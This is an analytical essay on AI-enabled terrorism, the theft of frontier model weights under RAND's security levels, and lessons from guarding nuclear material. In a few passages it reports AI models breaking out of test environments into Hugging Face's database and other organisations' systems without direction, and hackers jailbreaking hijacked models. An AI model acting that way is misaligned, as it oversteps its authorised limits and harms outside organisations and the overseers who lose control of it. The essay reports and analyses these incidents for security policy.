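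Hosted models may appear most often in these records partly because their misuse is easier to discover. Popular services also have so many users that some plotters will be among them by chance, just as some will have used a search engine.

### An armed group that uses chatbots routinely

The most detailed evidence about a terrorist organisation comes from Nigeria. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) describes interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group, in the summer of 2025 and early 2026. They told her that the group had used leading AI systems since 2023 to operate captured weapons, make bombs deadlier, study failed attacks and keep its plans secret. They said AI had also been important in learning to arm drones. A former commander told her that AI is accurate, whereas learning by trial and error can kill you.

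Former members have first-hand knowledge, and 27 people describing similar uses are more convincing than one arrest. They may also exaggerate, or credit AI with what an experienced fighter taught them, and Juelich couldn't watch them work. Still, the interviews cast doubt on the common assumption that armed groups lack the skills to get much out of AI, since asking a chatbot how to use a captured gun takes hardly any skill.

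Juelich's other example is Yemen's Houthi movement, which used Claude Code instead of a human programmer to write guidance software for a rocket. The Houthis govern territory, so they are not a small, scattered actor, but they used a commercial service that anyone can pay for.

Brobst adds that Islamic State has circulated a guide to AI tools and trains people in person. Its members have asked AI for help with homemade bombs and remote-controlled vehicles to carry them, although the group most often uses AI to make propaganda. An al-Qaida affiliate has also reportedly run workshops on AI propaganda. These groups are using models already on the market, and nothing in these accounts suggests that any of them is trying to train one.

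### Ordinary attacks or mass-casualty weapons

Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI to change terrorism gradually. Guns and several kinds of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade, and they think groups will keep using these weapons because they work. A new weapon that fails wastes money and exposes the people who made it. Many attacks collapse because the attackers panic or can't organise themselves, and a chatbot doesn't stop people panicking. Byman and Subrahmanian therefore predict that low-level attackers will become modestly more competent. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) similarly argue in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* that terrorists prefer cheap, reliable technology and that many of the feared uses of AI are hypothetical.

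Hadley accepts most of this but draws a different conclusion. A stripped model running on a private computer is itself cheap, easy to adapt and hard to observe, so it should appeal to terrorists if they prefer simple tools. That is a good reason to expect more use of stripped models, but it doesn't show that the attacks will involve weapons more sophisticated than bombs.

Brobst thinks AI companies have concentrated on weapons of mass destruction and neglected conventional attacks, which already kill thousands of people a year. He compares the Boston Marathon bombing, which killed five, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168, and attributes much of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics. If AI closed that gap, conventional attacks could become far deadlier. The comparison probably overstates what a chatbot could do. The Oklahoma bombers had military training, and they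 had to obtain and move thousands of pounds of material, which is hard to hide even with good advice.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a group like Aum Shinrikyo could achieve far more devastating results with step-by-step help from AI. Byman and Subrahmanian doubt that most groups would want to cause such devastation, since even Islamic State has supporters it would rather not infect. They make an exception for cults and for people the FBI calls nihilistic violent extremists, who hate society as a whole and have no followers to protect. The typical terrorist's preferences therefore don't help much in judging whether one of these few actors will succeed.

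AI is almost certainly more likely to be used in conventional attacks than in biological ones, and all the recorded cases support this, but that doesn't settle which risk is larger. Suppose, using invented figures, that conventional terrorism kills 5,000 people a year and AI makes it 5% deadlier, adding 250 deaths. AI would add the same number of expected deaths if it raised the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills a million people by one in 4,000. Nobody can measure a probability that small, and a few years of records without such an attack would be unsurprising whether the true figure was one in 4,000 or one in 400.

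Someone planning a shooting or a crude bomb can already get whatever help AI offers from today's chatbots, or from an old open-weight model that has had its safeguards removed and can't be recalled, so keeping new weights secret does little to prevent these attacks. Secrecy may still do a lot to prevent biological attacks, because current open-weight models may not yet be good enough to get a novice through the laboratory work.

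### Predicting the first major attack

In October 2026 Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, including Juelich. The paper examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack, and makes nine predictions that events could prove wrong.

Casper told the Harvard Gazette that they count a terrorist incident as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. These thresholds are similar to those in some laws on frontier AI. They expect such an incident to involve hacking or biological or chemical weapons, and to come from either an open-weight model or a hosted model with poor safeguards.

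They exclude well-guarded hosted models because a provider can combine refusal training, filters and user monitoring. Casper thinks these safeguards together are very secure, though not perfect, when a company applies them well. Open-weight developers have far fewer tools, and he estimates that altering a model for harm costs a few thousand dollars at most. That seems low for the largest models, which can cost a million dollars or more to adapt.

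The prediction about the source is fairly broad. Nearly every model a small actor could get is either open-weight or hosted by somebody, and after an attack people might be tempted to describe any hosted model involved as poorly guarded. Listing the services considered well guarded before any attack would allow a sharper test. The Anthropic espionage case shows the difficulty, because the company was monitoring its service and the group still got into some of its targets before Anthropic stopped it.

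Casper sees credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now". He thinks hacking is the nearest danger because models such as Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are already extremely good at finding flaws and persisting with an attack. Open models stay about six months behind, so he expects one with similar hacking ability around Christmas 2026.

The six months match Epoch AI's estimate for hacking, but Casper's date depends on someone publishing such a model. Chinese developers have started holding models back, so his date could easily be wrong by several months. He is less sure about biological and chemical attacks, because there is less open research and no major incident to learn from.

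To test the predictions, investigators will have to find out which model an attacker used, which may be impossible if the model ran on a private computer.

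## Whether small actors can steal frontier weights

As far as anyone knows, none of the recorded plots and attacks involved stolen weights. But a theft could be worse than most of them, because it might give a small group a model that the developer had deliberately kept private.

### What a thief gets and still needs

Copying the file that holds a model's weights costs almost nothing, however much the model cost to train. Because the original stays in place, the developer may not notice the theft for a long time. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) introduced the terms the field usually uses to describe thieves and defences.

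The size of the weights gives some protection against theft. Frontier models take up terabytes, and sending one terabyte at 100 megabits a second takes about 22 hours. Somebody might notice the transfer in that time. Training methods are harder to guard. RAND's later report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a person can pass on a training method in a short conversation.

RAND says a thief also needs the model's architecture, which is the layout of its network, and computing power to run the model. The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights, and RAND expected the computing to cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

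That half-cent price applies to a busy commercial service. A thief normally has to pay for enough connected chips to hold the whole model in memory, even to answer one question at a useful speed. A one-terabyte model needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which in practice means two servers of eight. At $2 per chip-hour, they cost about $770 a day. A criminal gang could pay that for months, and a lone individual could pay it for a day or two.

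Software and staff are probably a bigger obstacle. Free programs can run most published models, partly because the models' developers want them to, but nobody has adapted those programs to a private model. The thief needs engineers who can adapt them, and may also need to fine-tune away the model's refusals. As with open-weight models, only one team has to succeed, because if it posts a working copy, other people need only the chips.

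Small criminals are stealing access to unprotected AI services, which is easier than stealing frontier weights. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes a decoy that the security company Symantec set up to look like an unprotected AI service. Hackers sent it the full instructions for an automated attack tool, expecting a working model to carry them out. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, though most were only searches for models to use.

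Hackers who steal access in this way don't need their own chips, software or engineers, because the victim supplies them. Stealing access also hides the hackers from the provider, which would otherwise ban their accounts. But commercial models still have safeguards, so the hackers had to include a jailbreak in their instructions. Someone who wants a model with no safeguards has more reason to want the weights.

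### Five classes of thief, five levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies and six from national security agencies. It used these interviews and published evidence to define the five classes of attacker that Zhang summarises, and five *security levels*, SL1 to SL5. Each level should stop one more class than the one below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples | Independent layers of defence |
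|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists, and hackers who try everyone at random | – |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Individual professionals, and capable groups with other priorities | – |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, rich terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, corporate spies | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their routine work | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | 4 |
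| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A handful of operations | 8 |

A dash means that RAND sets no number.

SL3 matters most for keeping weights from small actors. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. To reach SL3, a company has to give fewer people access to the weights and let the rest of its staff use a model without being able to copy it. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

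Higher security levels make work less convenient and less productive. In 2024 RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has since begun to set out requirements for that level, drawing on American rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets.

The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2, and argued only over details of SL3. They disagreed deeply about the top two levels, SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, and others thought nothing would seriously slow the best state hackers. RAND's framework is therefore a better guide to stopping criminals than to stopping governments.

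### Where companies say they stand

Companies don't publicly state which of these levels they have reached, according to *Security*, a specialist's talk posted by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker adds that some developers still keep weights on researchers' own machines and laptops. A company that allows this does not meet even SL2, which requires keeping weights only on servers.

Companies do publish descriptions of the thieves they are trying to stop. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a stricter security standard aimed at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. One measure limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so a file that large takes longer to steal. Anthropic did not claim it could stop state hackers who singled it out, or the most sophisticated insiders.

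Anthropic's stated target was roughly SL3, though it left an important gap for insiders. That is the right target for defending against small actors if the company meets it, but outsiders mostly have to rely on the company's own account of whether it does.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside assessment, shows that some of these promises commit a company to little. One developer pledged to follow RAND's recommendations and make theft "extremely difficult for non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors". The assessment gave the developer 0% for setting measurable security targets for each level of danger, because it had set none.

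The same pledge applies only "if and when" the company sees evidence that its models have become good at dangerous tasks. By then, a thief may already have the weights. Some of RAND's measures take years to put in place, so a company that waits for the evidence will probably finish them too late.

### What has got out so far

The best-known leak of weights happened in 2023. Meta gave its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later somebody posted the files for anyone to download. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that a model had leaked through an employee of one of its customers. RAND counts these as one case, "and arguably two", of a leading model of its time leaking permanently.

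Neither leak required a state's resources or any hacking. The weights got out through people whom the developer had allowed to use them. Because both companies had shared their weights with outsiders, the leaks are weak evidence about how easily someone could steal weights from a well-guarded laboratory. Meta itself went on to publish the weights of later LLaMA models.

RAND's 2024 count includes no other leading model. This is some evidence that criminals hadn't stolen one by then, because they would probably try to sell the weights, demand a ransom or use them in ways somebody would notice. It is poor evidence about states, because a government would keep the theft secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said most of the serious state operations they knew of had never become public.

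Thieves have taken code and documents more often than model weights. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and read employees' discussions of their work, but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. OpenAI's executives believed he was a private individual. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese firms.

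In October 2026 Cathedral, a start-up that sells hacking and defence tools to the US government, reported that, in a test, it had got into Anthropic's business systems through other companies' software. Its AI agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and staff messages, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. They did not reach source code or weights.

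Anthropic says its monitoring had flagged some of this activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of breaking the rules of its testing programme by not disclosing everything it had done. Alex Stamos, who runs security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

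RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили захист за 12 годин* recalls that an Anthropic developer who resigned in September had criticised the company for discussing critical work on ordinary messaging services such as Slack.

Stolen documents would help a rival company or a state much more than a small group. A laboratory with thousands of chips can use a better training method immediately, but a small group would still have to pay for a training run. The documents would be useful to the group mainly as a step towards stealing the weights, for example by showing who has access to them.

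### Whether only states can rob a well-guarded laboratory

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights and rates how feasible each is for each class of attacker. It rates eight as feasible for states but not for amateurs, professionals, criminals or insiders. The other 30 don't seem to require a state.

These ratings assume that the victim is an average technology company at SL1, and they count an attempt as a success even if it only brings the thief closer to the weights. They therefore show that criminals could threaten a careless developer, but not that criminals could steal weights from a careful one.

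If "well-guarded" means SL3, the claim that only states can steal the weights is nearly true by definition. A laboratory at that level can usually stop criminals and its own employees, so a successful thief will usually be a state. The dispute is over how many laboratories are at SL3, and there is too little public evidence to settle it. An employee with access to the weights may be able to steal them without a state's help or much skill.

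Even if each small actor is unlikely to steal the weights, the chance that at least one succeeds can be high. If 50 gangs each try once, with an independent 2% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. In practice the probability would be lower, because a defence that stops one gang will often stop the next.

A thief can also choose the victim, and might prefer a slightly older model from a company with weaker security. Until recently there was little point in stealing from most of the leading Chinese developers, because they released their weights publicly. Now that Alibaba has withheld its flagship and DeepSeek may withhold some models, these companies have weights worth stealing, and outsiders know very little about how they protect them.

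### AI systems that break into networks

Cathedral's human researchers tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. They then switched to other companies' products and used AI agents, which found a way in within 12 hours. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) treats this mainly as a weakness in business software. Because the target and the tools changed at about the same time, it is hard to tell how much of the success was due to the AI.

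In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a closed test environment and into Hugging Face's production database without anyone directing them there. The breach exposed internal datasets and user credentials, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing* (2026) describes three occasions when Claude got into outside organisations' systems.

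None of these systems took a frontier model's weights, but they did work that would once have needed a skilled team. RAND defines its classes by the resources and abilities behind an operation, and gives kinds of people only as examples. So if an AI system lets a gang work as well as an intelligence agency's routine hackers, the gang belongs in the fourth class. A laboratory that was secure enough to stop criminals in 2024 may not be now, even if its security hasn't got worse.

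So far the people with the best tools have mostly been on the defenders' side. thezvi noted in *AI #192*, a newsletter issue from late October 2026, that authorised testers and other well-meaning hackers had carried out most of the important break-ins. Cathedral is a poor stand-in for a gang, since it has well-known investors and its customers include federal agencies. OpenAI's tests combined GPT-5.6 Sol with a more capable unreleased model, and the company had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks.

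A gang would have to use a hosted model, whose provider may notice, or wait for a good enough open-weight one. The wait could be short. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*, Matt Suiche, an engineer at the security company Tolmo, claims that his firm's agents already get similar results without the latest models. Tolmo sells such agents, so he has a reason to praise them, but his claim is plausible because open-weight models trail frontier models in hacking by four to seven months.

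Laboratories can use the same kind of model to find their own weaknesses first, and a frontier developer should have a better model than any thief. But Anthropic's weak point was software it had bought from a supplier. A developer can't repair that software itself, and the supplier may not have access to the best models.

### Whether a state's theft would reach small actors

A state's theft of a model would help terrorists or criminals only if the weights then spread beyond that state. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes how a thief could strip out a model's safeguards and redistribute it at scale. There is no public case of a state's hackers doing this, so the evidence has to come from comparable cases.

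The closest precedent I would trust is a leak of hacking tools. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools that had belonged to the US National Security Agency. Four weeks later, the WannaCry attack used one of them to infect 200,000 computers in 150 countries, according to figures RAND cites.

This shows that even an agency that specializes in secrecy can lose a dangerous file, and that others can use it within weeks. However, the American government blamed the best-known attack, WannaCry, on another state, North Korea. Criminals also used the tool, for example to mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines. Stolen weights would spread less easily than a small program that runs on ordinary computers.

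Deliberate resale seems the least likely way for weights to spread. Selling copies of a stolen frontier model would reduce a government's advantage over its rivals and reveal the theft. A corrupt official or contractor doesn't share those interests, and the more people a government lets use the model, the more likely one of them is to leak it. LLaMA leaked about a week after Meta shared it with outside researchers, though a state would presumably choose its users more carefully.

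The abilities of a stolen model could also spread without the weights themselves spreading. A government might give the weights to its own companies, which could train their models on the stolen one and publish the results. Something similar may already be happening without any theft of weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that American agencies have accused six firms based in China of extracting abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. When such a firm publishes its weights, some of those abilities become available to everyone.

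In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want laboratories to be secure enough to stop rich terrorist groups and ideological insiders, but not necessarily superpowers. They argue that keeping out the best state hackers could take years and would drive away foreign researchers. They also think that publishing the weights of a model able to help make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than a rival superpower stealing them, because publishing them would let anyone use the model.

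For the danger from small actors, their target is reasonable if weights stolen by a state seldom leak, or leak slowly. The delay matters because open-weight models will eventually match the stolen one anyway. Suppose that this takes *L* months from when the developer finishes the model, that the state steals it after *S* months, and that the stolen copy takes another *R* months to reach small actors. Then

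head start = *L* − *S* − *R*

If *L* is 6 months, *S* is 2 and *R* is 1, small actors get the ability three months early. If the copy takes a year to leak, they gain nothing, because they could already have downloaded an equally good model. Estimates of the lag usually start from a model's public release, so *L* is somewhat longer for a model that its developer keeps private first.

The head start that small actors would get from a leaked copy would be much longer if developers stopped publishing strong weights. With *L* at 24 months, a copy that took a year to leak would still give them a head start of ten months. Successful limits on release would therefore make it more important to protect weights from both states and criminals.

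## Guarding fissile material as a model for guarding weights

For decades, governments have tried to keep terrorists from getting the uranium and plutonium needed for nuclear bombs. People who want to guard model weights or AI chips often cite this effort as a precedent. *Superintelligence Strategy*, for example, proposes treating advanced chips like enriched uranium. The two problems look alike, since in both a small group might use something that only a rich organisation could make.

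### Why governments guard the material

A nuclear explosion needs *fissile material*, whose atoms can sustain a fast chain reaction. In practice, this is plutonium or *highly enriched uranium*. Natural uranium is less than 1% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the reaction, while highly enriched uranium is at least 20%. Separating the isotopes is difficult and expensive, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* calls it the main barrier to producing uranium for weapons. Plutonium normally comes from chemically processing used reactor fuel, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021). Only states have produced either material in the amounts a bomb needs.

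Knowing how to build a crude bomb is less of a barrier than getting the fissile material. Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, cites a 1977 study for the US Congress, which found that a small group with no secret documents could potentially build one if it had the material. Terrorists may also be impossible to deter, and governments can't recall knowledge that has already spread. But they can still guard the material, which exists in limited quantities at places its owners know. Litwak, in *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism*, adds that a state would be the source of either the weapon or the material, whether a group bought, stole or built its bomb.

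The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that governments aren't diverting material to weapons. It plans its inspections around a *significant quantity*, which is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that these are the approximate amounts at which the agency can no longer rule out a bomb, not the minimum needed to make one, as people often describe them. They also allow for material lost during manufacture.

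Some experts think the IAEA's figures are much too high. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, and the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes a proposal to cut the IAEA's figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. Resistance to lower figures is partly financial. Moore calculates that halving the plutonium figure would require inspections about twice as often, and the IAEA is already short of money. Even the critics want a fixed number, though a lower one, because the physics of a chain reaction doesn't change from year to year.

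### What governments have done since 1991

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, it left weapons and fissile material at many sites whose guards and scientists were suddenly poor. Two American senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, persuaded Congress to pay for destroying weapons and securing material in the former Soviet states. In *The Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn (2008) told the Senate that the difference in security at many sites since 1994 was "like night and day". He still thought the highest risks of theft were in the former Soviet Union, in Pakistan, and at research reactors that run on highly enriched uranium. Most of the cooperation with Russia ended in the 2010s.

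The Nunn-Lugar programme dealt with material, but designs leaked too. In early 2004 the world learned that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, who had copied designs for enrichment centrifuges while working in the Netherlands in the 1970s, had run a network that sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. That April the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires every state to outlaw the acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by non-state groups and to secure the related materials. Older treaties mainly bound governments, so the resolution closed a gap, but each government carries it out for itself and some do so poorly.

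Four nuclear security summits followed between 2010 and 2016. Leaders from about 50 countries made specific promises, such as giving up their highly enriched uranium, and several countries did so. The promises were voluntary, and Russia didn't attend the last summit.

The IAEA also runs a database to which 145 states report lost, stolen or smuggled radioactive material. It contained 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Reported incidents rose from 147 in 2024 to 236 in 2025, but the IAEA attributes the increase to late reports of older incidents. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that 359 of the incidents were likely connected with trafficking or malicious use, and that only 14% involved nuclear material. Most of the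 rest involved material such as medical and industrial radiation sources, which can't be made into a nuclear bomb.

Cases involving bomb material are much rarer. IAEA (2019) lists 12 trafficking cases with highly enriched uranium and two with plutonium between 1993 and 2018. An earlier IAEA fact sheet counted 18, so the agency may have reclassified a few. Most seizures involved grams, and the last one involving kilograms was in 1994.

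This is fairly reassuring, though the database only includes what governments noticed and chose to report, so nobody knows how many sales succeeded. Bunn found that none of the known cases with stolen bomb material seemed to involve a real buyer, but he points out that police are least likely to catch competent thieves with buyers.

### Estimating the risk of a terrorist bomb

In *Nuclear Terrorism* (2004), the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison judged that unless governments changed course, a nuclear terrorist attack on America in the following decade was more likely than not. He thought such an attack was preventable because terrorists can't make fissile material. He wanted governments to lock up all existing weapons and material, stop new countries from producing more, and accept no new nuclear-armed states.

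Bunn's model, published two years later, breaks the risk into steps. He assumes that two terrorist groups in the world are capable of trying and that each has a 30% chance of making a serious attempt in a given year, which gives an average of 0.6 attempts a year. Each attempt uses one of four routes.

| Route to the material or a weapon | Chance that a group chooses it | Chance that it works | Product |
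|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Theft with an insider | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Purchase on the black market | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Supply by a state | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The products add up to 0.20, so an attempt has a one in five chance of getting the material. Bunn then gives the group a 40% chance of turning it into a working bomb and a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it:

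chance per attempt = 0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056

chance per year = 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6 ≈ 0.034

chance in ten years = 1 − (1 − 0.034)¹⁰ ≈ 0.29

If an attack would cost $4 trillion, the expected loss over the decade is $1.17 trillion. Bunn presents the inputs as one plausible set and invites readers to substitute their own. The model is mainly useful for comparing policies. In one example, if better security halved the success rate of both kinds of theft, cut black-market success by 40% and discouraged a fifth of attempts, the risk over ten years would fall from 29% to 14%.

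Bunn also considers a counterterrorism policy that removes a fifth of the groups and makes the others 40% less likely to succeed. He calculates a ten-year risk of 9.4%, but this seems to be a mistake, because he applies the 40% reduction to the yearly probability of 3.4% instead of the 5.6% chance per attempt. The corrected risk is about 15%, so the two policies do about equally well in his examples.

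Lewis (2007), an arms control analyst, called Bunn's calculation plausible. He was responding to a claim that the risk was 20% a year, which compounds to nearly 90% over a decade. He would have put the risk about ten times lower.

The political scientist John Mueller thinks the risk is far smaller still. In *Atomic Obsession* (2009), he lists about 20 things that terrorists would have to get right. If each had a 50% chance of success, the plot would have about a one in a million chance of succeeding. The Cato Institute's *Nuclear Alarmism* similarly criticizes the inference that, because hijackers with box cutters destroyed two skyscrapers, terrorists would soon acquire nuclear weapons.

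Mueller is right that plots need many things to go well, but his estimate depends heavily on how he divides up the task. If each step has a 50% chance of success, dividing the same plot into 20 steps instead of ten lowers the estimate from about one in a thousand to about one in a million. His steps also aren't independent, since a group competent enough to get through the first ten is more likely than most to get through the others.

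Michael Levi, in *On Nuclear Terrorism* (2007), accepts that governments should secure material but warns against relying on that alone. Security will never be perfect, and a plot that gets past it can still fail because of an informer, a suspicious supplier or a border check. No single measure has to be reliable, because the plotters have to get past all of them. Bunn agrees that later defences have some value, but he compares catching a stolen bomb at the border to a football team defending on its own goal line, with the line stretched over thousands of kilometres.

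No terrorist has detonated a nuclear bomb in the 20 years since Bunn's article. If his yearly probability had been right throughout, the chance of no attack would have been about 50%, so the record is only weak evidence against his estimate. With Mueller's odds, the chance would have been close to 100%. The absence of attacks is therefore some evidence for the sceptics, though security also improved. Allison's estimate looks too high, unless governments did enough to change the course he warned about.

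It is also uncertain how much credit the guards deserve, because few groups seem to have tried to get fissile material. The Belfer Center's *The U.S.-Russia Joint Threat Assessment of Nuclear Terrorism* names only al-Qaida, groups from the North Caucasus and Aum Shinrikyo as having systematically sought nuclear weapons. In 2006 some research reactors with highly enriched uranium had just a night watchman and a chain-link fence, but Bunn found no confirmed case of terrorists attacking a site to steal the material, which he calls a puzzle. Guarding weights will probably be harder, because a stolen model has many more potential buyers than stolen uranium. A business competitor or an ordinary criminal could make money with it.

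### Deterring the state that holds the bomb

A government could hand a nuclear bomb to terrorists and hope nobody found out. President George W. Bush regarded hostile states as the most likely source of such weapons for terrorists, and this fear helped justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003. But Bunn thought states would almost never do this, because they would give up control of their most powerful weapon and risk the destruction of their own government.

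Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, tested part of this reasoning with records of non-nuclear terrorist attacks. A state would have reason to give terrorists a bomb only if it expected to stay anonymous, since a leader who didn't fear retaliation could launch the bomb himself. Investigators had identified the group behind 73% of high-casualty attacks in general, and behind 97% of attacks that killed ten or more people on the territory of the United States or a major ally. Identifying the group would probably lead them to its sponsor, because few states sponsor terrorism, most groups have only one or two sponsors, and Pakistan was the only sponsor with nuclear weapons or enough material to make one.

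In the Belfer Center policy brief *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, Lieber and Press credit the high attribution rates more to ordinary detective work, such as phone intercepts, informers and tips from allies, than to *nuclear forensics*, which traces material to its reactor or mine by its mix of isotopes. They also complain that officials who disparage American tracing abilities weaken deterrence.

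*Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* (2007), an earlier article from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, called the prospects for this kind of deterrence uncertain. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, finds Lieber and Press persuasive but notes that the attribution rate for terrorist attacks of all sizes was only 40% to 45%. She also notes that they assume the material comes from a state, when it could come from a renegade individual such as Khan. A threat against Pakistan's government might not have stopped Khan, who was selling nuclear technology for himself.

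In Bunn's model, if undeterred states supplied material half the times a group asked, instead of one time in twenty, the ten-year risk would rise from 29% to 40%, with his other inputs unchanged. Perfect deterrence would lower it only to 28%, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from theft and the black market. Threats can therefore discourage governments from giving material away, but protecting it from everyone else requires physical security.

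Leah cites Allison's 2008 question of whether leaders would guard their weapons better if they expected others to hold them responsible even for stolen ones. They probably would, but a government that expects punishment for a theft also has a reason to hide it, even in the first days, when other countries most need to know.

### Uranium, weights and chips compared

| Property | Fissile material | Model weights | AI chips |
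|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone copy it? | No | Yes, almost for free | No |
| Does use consume it? | Yes, a bomb uses up its material | No | No, though chips wear out over years |
| Can others detect it? | With difficulty, because its radiation is weak | Hardly, except during a large transfer | A large data centre is easy to find, and a few chips are not |
| Can police recover it? | Yes, if they find it | They can seize a copy but not prove that it was the last | Yes |
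| Does the amount needed shrink over time? | No, apart from a limited saving through skill | Yes, as smaller models reach a given ability | Yes, for a given ability |
| Who makes it? | A few states and companies under their control | A few companies at the frontier, many behind it | A few companies |

The biggest practical difference is that weights can be copied. A nuclear inspector can compare what a site should hold with what it does hold, and a missing 8 kilograms of plutonium should show up as a gap in the accounts. If someone copies a model, nothing is missing. The nearest substitute for this accounting is to monitor how much data leaves the building, but a patient insider could evade that by taking a little at a time, as a nuclear insider might. At 5 gigabytes a day, copying a terabyte would take 200 days.

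Because weights can be copied, a single theft can supply every buyer, and each buyer can supply others. A thief who steals enough uranium for one bomb can supply only one buyer, so the next group needs another theft. One successful theft of weights would therefore raise every other group's odds of getting them on the black market, whereas Bunn's model treats attempts as independent.

Some properties of fissile material also make it hard to guard. A bomb's worth would fit in a briefcase, and Bunn writes that once material has left a site, the difficulty of finding it multiplies a thousandfold. Stolen uranium is easier to detect and recover than a stolen computer file, but doing so is still very hard. Weights have one advantage over fissile material, since their owner can encrypt them. More than half of the 730 thefts and attempted thefts in the IAEA's database happened during transport, and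 a thief who intercepted an encrypted model between data centres would have nothing useful. The model has to be decrypted to run, however, so encryption doesn't protect it from someone who controls the computer that runs it.

The last row of the table matters most for open-weight models. The nuclear approach assumes that holders want to keep their material, but some AI developers publish their models. Suppose that half of all attempts to obtain a dangerous AI model consist of downloading a published one, which always works, and that the rest use Bunn's four routes with his odds. The chance that an attempt succeeds is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.20, or 60%. Halving the success rate of all four routes would bring this down to 55%. If nobody had published such a model, the same improvement would have cut the chance from 20% to 10%.

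### If a bomb needed less uranium every year

To show why a fixed AI capability is so hard to contain, Toner imagines nuclear technology improving so that a small bomb needs less uranium each year and the uranium needs less enrichment. At first, governments could watch the big enrichment plants and large shipments, as they do now. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

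Epoch AI's middle estimate is that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI performance falls sixfold a year. If the uranium needed for a bomb fell at that rate, 25 kilograms would become about 4 kilograms after one year and 3 grams after five. Most of the seizures in the IAEA's records would then have involved enough material for a bomb. Soil typically contains around 3 grams of uranium per tonne, and less than 1% of that is uranium-235, so about 150 tonnes of soil, roughly the top metre of a small garden, would contain enough for a bomb.

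Nuclear controls haven't had to keep up with a falling number like this. Even so, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan note in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that enforcing them took decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and sometimes military confrontation. The controls were at least partly enforceable because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck that is hard to get around. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no equivalent, because the main techniques are public and rivals catch up with the frontier within months. Governments also didn't have to rebuild the nuclear regime every few years, whereas a regime for AI would erode constantly, and a single breakthrough that made training cheap could break it.

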